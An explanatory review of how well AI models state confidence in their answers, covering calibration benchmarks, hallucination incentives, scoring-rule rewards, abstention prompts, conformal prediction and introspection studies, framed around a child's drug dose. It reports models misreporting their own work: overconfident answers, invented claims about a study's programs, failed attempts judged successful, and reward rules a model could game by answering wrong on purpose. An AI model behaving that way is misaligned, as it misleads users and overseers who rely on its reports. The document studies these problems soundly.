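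Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score because Gemini got more answers right, while Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence separated them best of all, though one person is too few to support a claim about people in general. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better if it had given a confidence of 55 every time. It is one of the newer models in the test, so calibration doesn't automatically improve with each release.

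Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its score from 0.141 to 0.117. At high effort it scored 0.121, too close to the standard result to rank the two. On the questions nobody could be expected to answer, the best models sensibly stated about 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options contained clues to the right answer.

### A September 2026 audit

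Later models do not seem uniformly better at longer tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents and ran each question three times. In one version the models had only the documents they needed, and in the other they had to search the full collection.

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. The table shows results for the full collection, using 90% as the confidence below which a person would recheck an answer. It excludes the few answers given without a stated confidence.

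| Model | Average confidence, 90% and over | Right, 90% and over | Errors, 90% and over | Answers under 90% | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4% | 81.4% | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 79.6% | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 97.4% | 78.2% | 22 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 9 | 37 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 7 | 37 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.0% | 93.4% | 5 | 47 | 27 |

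Rechecking every answer given with less than 90% confidence would mean reviewing 47 of Qwen3.8-Max's answers and would catch 27 of its 32 errors. The same rule would catch only 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 errors. Because the two models made similar numbers of errors, comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference.

These figures come from an automatic grader that sometimes marked right answers wrong, for instance when a date was in an unexpected format. Sánchez found that accepting a list of equivalent answers would change 46 of roughly 1,500 marks from wrong to right. The grading errors probably make the models look more overconfident than they are. But with only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap would vanish only if 19 of its 21 errors were grading mistakes. The sample is also small, and three attempts at one question are not independent, so the table is a poor basis for ranking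 models with similar results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the top in ConfidenceBench. In the audit, when it was given only the relevant documents, its stated confidence averaged 99.9%, but only 85% of its answers were right. A hospital can't assume that a model with good calibration on a published test will be as well calibrated on the hospital's own questions.

### The newest models: answering or declining

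*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a broad source of evidence on the models of autumn 2026, though it doesn't ask them to state probabilities. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health and law, and a model may answer or decline each one. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining scores 0, so an answer with a chance *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, and guessing raises the expected score only if *p* is above 50%. A hospital would want a much higher threshold for answers about drug doses.

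Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on the current version of the test. The difference means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right.

Artificial Analysis calls this last share the hallucination rate:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

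Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next at 8%. A low rate means that a model seldom guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

When the test came out in November 2025, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and Artificial Analysis (2025) reported rates more than three times as high for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The large fall to 4% is not a clean measure of progress, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced and revised many of the questions in October. The test also can't show whether an answer Fable 5.2 gives has a 55% or a 99% chance of being right, which the nurse would want to know.

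### Confidence in a long document

So far each answer has been a single fact. If the assistant writes a discharge letter with 50 factual claims and adds "98% sure", the figure could mean that about 98% of the claims are right, or that there is a 98% chance that the whole letter has no errors. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that the letter has no errors is only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

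Errors in real documents are rarely independent. If the assistant misreads the child's weight, every dose in the letter may be wrong. This clustering raises the chance of a perfect letter above 36%, but it also means that a bad letter contains many errors. One overall figure shows neither possibility, so the nurse would need a confidence for each claim, or at least for each dose.

A model's tone is no guide to which of its claims to doubt. Sánchez describes a working session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results and, in the same responses, made three unfounded claims about how the study worked, including an invented purpose for one of the programs. Nothing in the wording set these claims apart, and Sánchez found them by checking the source files. This single incident doesn't show how often such errors occur. Sánchez proposes attaching to each claim a pointer to evidence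 that someone else can open and check. This lets readers look for errors directly, though it doesn't estimate the chance of one.

### Confidence in an agent's task

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and correcting its own mistakes, so small risks add up. If failures are independent and the agent can't recover from them, twenty steps that each succeed 98% of the time have a 67% chance of all succeeding.

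Sánchez's audit suggests that a model's stated confidence may hardly change as questions require more linked look-ups. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups, but only 67% of those that needed five. Its stated confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their own success before starting tasks such as configuring a server or repairing software. The tasks require typing commands into a computer and are checked automatically. The models were GLM-5.2, a leading open model, and two small models with fewer than 10 billion weights each. Each model tried every task 32 times.

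| Model | Success, TBLite | Overestimate | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models' predictions were lower for the harder set of tasks, but they fell by less than the models' success rates did. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 made the same prediction and succeeded 26 times.

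GLM-5.2's predictions had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21, but a fixed prediction of 72.8% for every task would have scored about 0.20 or better. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows the average success rate before running the tasks. But an operator with a record of past tasks could do about as well by using the agent's usual success rate as by asking the agent.

An agent has more evidence of whether it succeeded after it finishes a task, because it can examine error messages and test results. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 completed attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and had it pick the one most likely to have passed. A random pick would succeed 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would reach 85.0%. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%, about halfway between the two, and Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2% judging its own attempts.

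A model's assessment of its success isn't always more accurate after it attempts a task than before. Before starting one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success. It succeeded in only one of 32 attempts, but afterwards judged 31 of the 32 successful.

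## Training a model to state its doubt or decline to answer

Developers can try to correct overconfidence in training, but they need some idea of what causes it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to the ordinary ways of training and grading models. Their argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining produces a model that makes some false statements, even if everything in its training text is true.
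2. A test that marks answers only right or wrong gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can't lose and might win.
3. Most of the well-known tests mark answers this way.
4. Developers favour models and methods that score well on these tests, so they end up with models that guess.

### Why pretraining leaves some errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which can't reliably recognise true statements must also produce false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the source of the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. To take the test with a language model, count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If the model misjudges a share *M* of the test, then

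error rate ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of plausible true statements. The term δ compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts with the share of the source text that they really make up.

The proof adds up two kinds of falsehood:

- Every falsehood that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, it must produce them at least a tenth of the time.
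- If the model rejects a tenth of the true text, and δ is small, about a tenth of what it writes must be statements below the cut-off. True statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that space, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest is false.

A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of the test and δ is zero, at least 20% − 2/364, or just over 19%, of its statements must be false. A model can only memorise birthdays, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that, for such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

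Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ calibration, and conclude that a base model, which has only been pretrained, must be poorly calibrated if it never makes errors. Calibration here means that the model's output matches the training text, so their conclusion is not an argument against training models to state accurate confidence. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question about birthdays would be poorly calibrated in this sense, but could still state its confidence with perfect accuracy.

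The child's dose differs from the birthday example because the rule of 15 milligrams per kilogram appears in many documents. Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error that better fit the dose, including errors in the training text, questions unlike those in training, and models poorly suited to a task. As an example of the last cause, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out and found one.

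### Penalties that make doubt pay

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10 but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to say so in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then earns, on average,

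p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p / (1 − p) is greater than *L*. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner therefore sets

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2. With a penalty of 3, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by guessing, so it should decline.

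*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent rule that is easier to explain. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the same guess earns 0.60 on average, while declining earns 0.75.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short article on the same argument, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last three columns show the score per 100 questions under different penalties.

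| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. With any substantial penalty for errors, it scores far lower. Both models then score below zero, so either would have scored higher by declining every question. These penalties were applied after the models answered, and a model told the penalty in advance could decline more often. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule with each question in the tests that developers already compete on.

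### Objections to the argument

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data make a certain rate of hallucination unavoidable, and that bad grading raises it. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is unavoidable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a list of known answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else and so never hallucinates. They are right, but such a program answers very little. A useful assistant has to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the others, and many models lack the ability to tell them apart.

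Kalai and colleagues argue that larger models and web search will not eliminate guessing, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever a search fails. They also expect little from adding special tests for hallucination, because a model that does well on those will still lose marks on all the other tests.

Step 4 has the least evidence because it concerns what developers do. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and kept an answer only if the model judged its two attempts consistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change, though the experiment can't show that any developer has done so. The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience,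 which penalises wrong answers, has fallen steeply. This also fits the argument, although revised questions and better models may explain part of the fall.

A penalty that treats all errors alike also suits medicine poorly. Answering 250 milligrams instead of 240 would be harmless, while answering 1,000 could injure the child. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are too crude, but argue that three are better than two.

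### What post-training does to confidence

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave to the options were well calibrated after pretraining but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

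Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tracked this change through the training of four small open models. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points between the stage where models learn to imitate good answers and the stage where they learn from people's or models' preferences, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the logits with a fitted temperature nearly removed the difference in calibration, because the preference stage had made the probabilities more extreme but left their order almost intact.

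Stated confidence can suffer more. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for right answers. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's calibration error was 0.37, the same as that of a model that gets 63% right and claims 100% confidence every time. The pattern was the same on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where accuracy was 53.9% and calibration error 0.46. The model's confidence was also no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The reward ignored confidence, so nothing in training discouraged the model from claiming certainty.

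### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

R = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, used as a penalty. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best to state its actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p²*, which grows with *p*, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence yields 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty yields 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.20. Under the ordinary reward, the average would be 0.6 whatever confidence the model stated.

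Training must reward correctness as well as calibration. If it rewarded calibration alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods allowed this.

For the same reason, the penalty must be bounded. The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, since the penalty for a wrong answer grows without end as the stated confidence approaches 100%. With this penalty, an honest model earns on average

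p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At *p* = 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. Raising the reward for right answers shrinks the problem without removing it. With a reward of 5, an answer that has a 1% chance of being right gains 0.05 and loses 0.056 on average, so the model should still answer its hardest questions wrong on purpose. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is enough to outweigh it.

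### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The table compares the untrained model, the model trained only for right answers, the same model with a separate classifier that estimates its confidence, and the model trained with the new reward. The familiar questions are from HotpotQA, and the results for unfamiliar questions are averaged over six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
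|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, the reward almost eliminated miscalibration and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the untrained model's calibration error, but an ECE of 0.21 is still large. A hospital that trained its assistant on adult doses could not assume that the assistant's confidence would be accurate on questions about children's doses.

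Part of the improvement comes from having the model write about its doubts before it gives a number. When Damani and colleagues left this step out, the ECE on familiar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and answers shortened from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the same step to the model trained only for right answers lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward matters much more than the prompt.

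Their models also gave inconsistent confidences. When a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The sums stayed close to that on familiar questions but exceeded it on unfamiliar ones.

### Why models keep claiming 90%

Before any calibration training, models state high confidence almost always. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models and found confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of them. They argue that reinforcement learning has trouble changing this habit because it learns only from what the model happens to write. The pressure to state a given confidence *i* more often is

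πᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where πᵢ is how often the model states it now, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and ū is the model's average reward overall.

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.54 for stating 95% confidence and 0.24 for stating 40%. If the model chooses each figure half the time, the training pressure towards 40% is about 0.076. If it states 40% only once in a thousand answers, the pressure is about 0.0003, or 250 times weaker.

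Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and they give each attempt a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and that attempt's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, a right attempt gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%, so the average over all 50 is 60%. They then select examples so that every target appears equally often. The model learns the targets from both right and wrong attempts, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

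They tested the stage with five calibration rewards. ReDoubt trains the answers first and then the confidence alone, while the others train both together. RLCR is Damani and colleagues' reward. The table gives the ECE on familiar mathematics questions and unfamiliar general questions.

| Reward | Familiar | Familiar, with CalibSFT | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
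| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

The extra stage helped every time, and it made the choice of reward matter much less on unfamiliar questions. But it is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning. Used alone, CalibSFT made the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar questions more realistic on average but less useful for telling wrong answers from right ones. The ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, and the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

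Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the right-or-wrong signal with a smoother target. They sample several answers to each question, measure how widely the meanings spread, and convert the spread into a probability of error with a curve fitted to labelled questions. The model then receives a higher reward the closer its stated doubt is to that probability. On unfamiliar arithmetic questions the ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.33 for a reward based on the Brier score alone. The AUROC was 0.67 for both, so the method improved calibration but not the detection of errors. These results come from one small model and one unfamiliar test. Like semantic entropy, the target also misses wrong facts that the model has learned.

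*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list several answers with a confidence for each. In a test of medical diagnosis, the model used 510 tokens to list three conditions, while a model trained to give one answer used 1,378 tokens over three separate attempts. The lists contained more correct diagnoses overall, but the first diagnosis listed was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

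### Training on a scoring rule directly

Reinforcement learning is unnecessary if the model chooses from a fixed list and the right choice is known. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a model that reads a document, such as a court letter, and gives a probability to each option, such as the office that should handle it. Let *p_a* be the probability of option *a*, and let *c_a* be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. One reinforcement learning method draws an option at random according to these probabilities and gives it a reward of c_a − p_a. The average update is

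Σ_a p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ_a (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (p_a − c_a)²

The last expression is half the update from minimising the Brier score directly. Drawing options at random therefore only adds noise, so Antunes and colleagues train on the scoring rules themselves. They can safely include the logarithmic penalty because the label fixes the right option, and the model can't improve its score by choosing a wrong one.

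Reinforcement learning is still the right tool when only the result of the chosen action is known. It also suits free text, where nobody can list every possible answer. A hospital could use direct training for a small model that judges whether a proposed dose is too low, right or too high, but not for the assistant's written explanation.

### Whether models obey a stated rule

A developer can also reward a model for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for declining cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The size of the reward sets the balance between avoiding wrong answers and preserving accuracy. But a reward fixed in training gives every user the same balance, and a nurse asking about doses needs more caution than a student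 revising for a quiz. Kalai and colleagues' rule, which is written into the prompt, would let each user set how confident the model must be before it answers, if models followed it.

Moon tested this in November 2026 on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using 1,000 short factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below *t*. When *t* was 0.75, all 12 scored worse than if they had declined every question.

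The wording of the prompt affected how often models declined far more than the threshold did. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should make models decline more often, lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent decisions on about 40% of questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one, which would not happen if it compared a fixed estimate with the threshold.

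Poor self-knowledge is only part of the explanation. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them its probability of being right, and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly), the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about three points.

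Training for the rule helped somewhat. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, one model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an easier threshold it had not been trained on. A version trained at four thresholds answered more questions as the threshold fell, with 5% at 0.75, 27% at 0.5 and 64% at 0.3. But asking it to reply in a few words brought the share it answered at 0.75 back up to 93%. A hospital that relied on such training could lose the protection by making a seemingly harmless change to its prompt.

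None of these models is nearly as strong as the best models of late 2026. As Moon notes, the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiments abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

### What declining costs

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the model answers every question, then judges in a fresh conversation whether the answer is correct. The software uses questions with known answers to convert the model's probability of "yes" into an estimated success rate, and shows the answer only if that rate is above *t*. The table compares the average results of this method and the "I abstain" prompt across the 12 models.

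| Threshold | Answered, prompt | Right when answered, prompt | Answered, software | Right when answered, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Raising the software's threshold reduces both wrong and right answers, while the prompt gives nearly the same result at every setting. Moving the software's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts wrong answers from roughly 13% of all questions to under 1%, but right answers also fall, from about 33% to 4%. How many right answers are lost for each error removed depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). If confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the software could remove all the errors and keep all the right answers.

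The threshold also depends on the questions used to set it. When Moon fitted the conversion on trivia questions and applied it to another set with many obscure subjects, the software with a threshold of 0.75 answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than it would have by declining them all.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, using a threshold that mathematically guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the hospital has 99 past dosing questions with known answers and wants the right dose in the set 90% of the time.

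1. For each past question, the software takes the probability that the assistant gave to the right dose and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the assistant thought the right dose unlikely.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85.
3. For a new question, it shows every dose with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every dose with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee assumes that the new question is drawn from the same source as the old ones. The score of its right dose is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so at least 90% of the time it is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the right dose. In general, with *n* past questions and a permitted failure rate α, the software sets the cutoff at the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

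The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds however overconfident the model is. A bad model produces large sets. Training can't provide a guarantee this strong. Puri and colleagues draw the same contrast with their own method, which lists the most likely answers but doesn't guarantee that they cover any fixed share of the probability.

But the guarantee holds only on average over all questions. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 90% to 1,000 milligrams and 10% to 240 milligrams for the four-year-old's dose. The set then contains only 1,000 milligrams, which is the wrong dose. The guarantee can still hold if such errors are rare enough overall. If there are nine adults for every child, sets that contain the right dose for 98% of adults and 18% of children still contain it for 90% of people overall. The guarantee also doesn't mean that when a set contains a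 single dose, that dose is right 90% of the time.

The counting relies on exchangeability, which means that the old and new questions could swap places without changing the odds. This assumption fails when users' questions change. If a children's ward adopts the assistant and half the patients are now children, the same sets contain the right dose only 58% of the time, and the software's output doesn't show the drop. Antunes and colleagues point out that artificial calibration questions can't satisfy the assumption either, so the guarantee requires real questions from the place of use.

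The hospital can restore the guarantee for children by calibrating on children's questions alone. Because the assistant often assigns a low probability to the right dose for a child, the cut-off would fall, perhaps to 8%, and the nurse would see both 1,000 and 240 milligrams. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine children's questions and a 99% guarantee at least 99. With fewer, the set must include every possible dose to meet the guarantee.

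## Whether a model can report its own errors

Suppose the assistant tells the nurse 1,000 milligrams and adds "this answer may be wrong". The warning is right, but the assistant may attach it to every question about a child's dose. Anyone who knows that models struggle with children's doses could have written it without seeing this answer. A warning could also come from the model's own state as it answered, such as a failed attempt to recall the rule of 15 milligrams per kilogram. The model would then have privileged access, meaning access to facts about itself that an outside observer could not infer from the same text.

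A warning based only on the topic can score well in a test. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them about children's doses, and gets 30 of the dosing questions and 18 of the others wrong. It flags every dosing question and nothing else. It has then flagged 30 of the 48 wrong answers and only 70 of the 952 right ones, for an AUROC of about 0.78. But the AUROC among the dosing questions is 0.5 because they all get the same flag, so a nurse still can't tell which doses to check.

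### Four criteria for a self-report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. The blanket warning about children's doses meets only the first.

- *Accuracy*: the description is true. The warning passes here, because the dose is wrong.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state it describes. The warning fails, because the assistant would give it even if it had recalled the right rule.
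- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. An assistant that rereads "1,000 milligrams", multiplies 15 by 16 and notices the mismatch would also fail this criterion, although it would serve the nurse very well.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers a fact about its state, such as "this is a guess", before it reports it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model does this.

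A warning can therefore be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. The difference matters mainly when a hospital decides where to get its warnings. If the assistant has no privileged access to its own errors, warnings based on another model or a good record of past mistakes could be just as useful.

### Whether models predict their own mistakes best

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether a given answer was right, and predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The models could estimate the correctness of their multiple-choice answers quite accurately. But this does not establish that they have privileged access to their own states, because another model might have done as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing for privileged access by checking whether a model reports its own state better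 than a different model that has the same prompt and output.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions each of the two models would get right, without seeing the models' answers. Neither predicted its own correctness better than the other model did. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to its greater knowledge of the subjects.

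They then trained a much smaller model on the past results of eight models. Its predictions for Gemma3-27B had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a version trained on Gemma's results alone. Because it had learned which questions models tend to get wrong, it also beat Llama3-70B's own confidence by 0.265 on the same exam.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons could hide real self-knowledge. They recorded the internal representations of three models as each finished reading a question, and trained probes on them to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Over the full tests, probes on a model's own representations predicted its correctness little or no better than probes on another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs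 of success in one model usually predicted success in the other.

On questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own representations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The advantage for facts grew through the layers, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's attempt to retrieve facts from memory.

This is some of the best evidence of privileged information about real errors, but the effect is small. The selection of questions also puts the other model at a disadvantage, because its own signs of success are misleading on exactly these questions. A probe found the information, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could report it. In the example of the child's dose, recalling 15 milligrams per kilogram might leave such information in the model, but the multiplication probably would not.

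### Where a stated confidence comes from

A model's report could draw on its internal state even if it is no more accurate than an outside observer's. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B arrives at the confidence it states. They gave the model a trivia question with its own answer, then asked how confident it was.

The model had already computed its confidence by the line break straight after the answer, before it processed the request for a confidence rating. When the researchers replaced its internal state there with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Using a shorter prompt, they also blocked the position that produces the rating from drawing on the question and answer. This changed the rating only about 10% of the time, no more than blocking access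 to an irrelevant position did. Blocking access to the line break changed it about 21% of the time.

The judgement also contained information beyond the token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the model's internal state at the line break. This matters for catching errors, because a model whose confidence depends only on how strongly it favoured an answer will tend to rate whatever it chose as correct.

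So the report is grounded, in Lindsey's sense, and it concerns the model's ordinary answers. But the model judges its answer from the question and answer, which another model could read just as well. Its stated confidence was also not especially accurate, separating right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly attributes declining to answer to internal confidence signals and not to privileged access to whether the answer is right.

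### Planting a thought

A model's claim that it was guessing is hard to check because nobody knows its true state. Lindsey therefore planted a known state, using activation steering to add the concept of one of 50 words while the model wrote its reply. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

A trial counted as a success if the model answered yes, named the concept, and detected the injection before it mentioned the word. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed there was one. The same injections did not produce more yeses to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

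Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to catching an error. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread at an earlier point. The model seems to have compared the output with its earlier state. This comparison could expose words that someone else put into a reply, but not a wrong dose that the model produced itself, because the state that produced "1,000" agrees with it.

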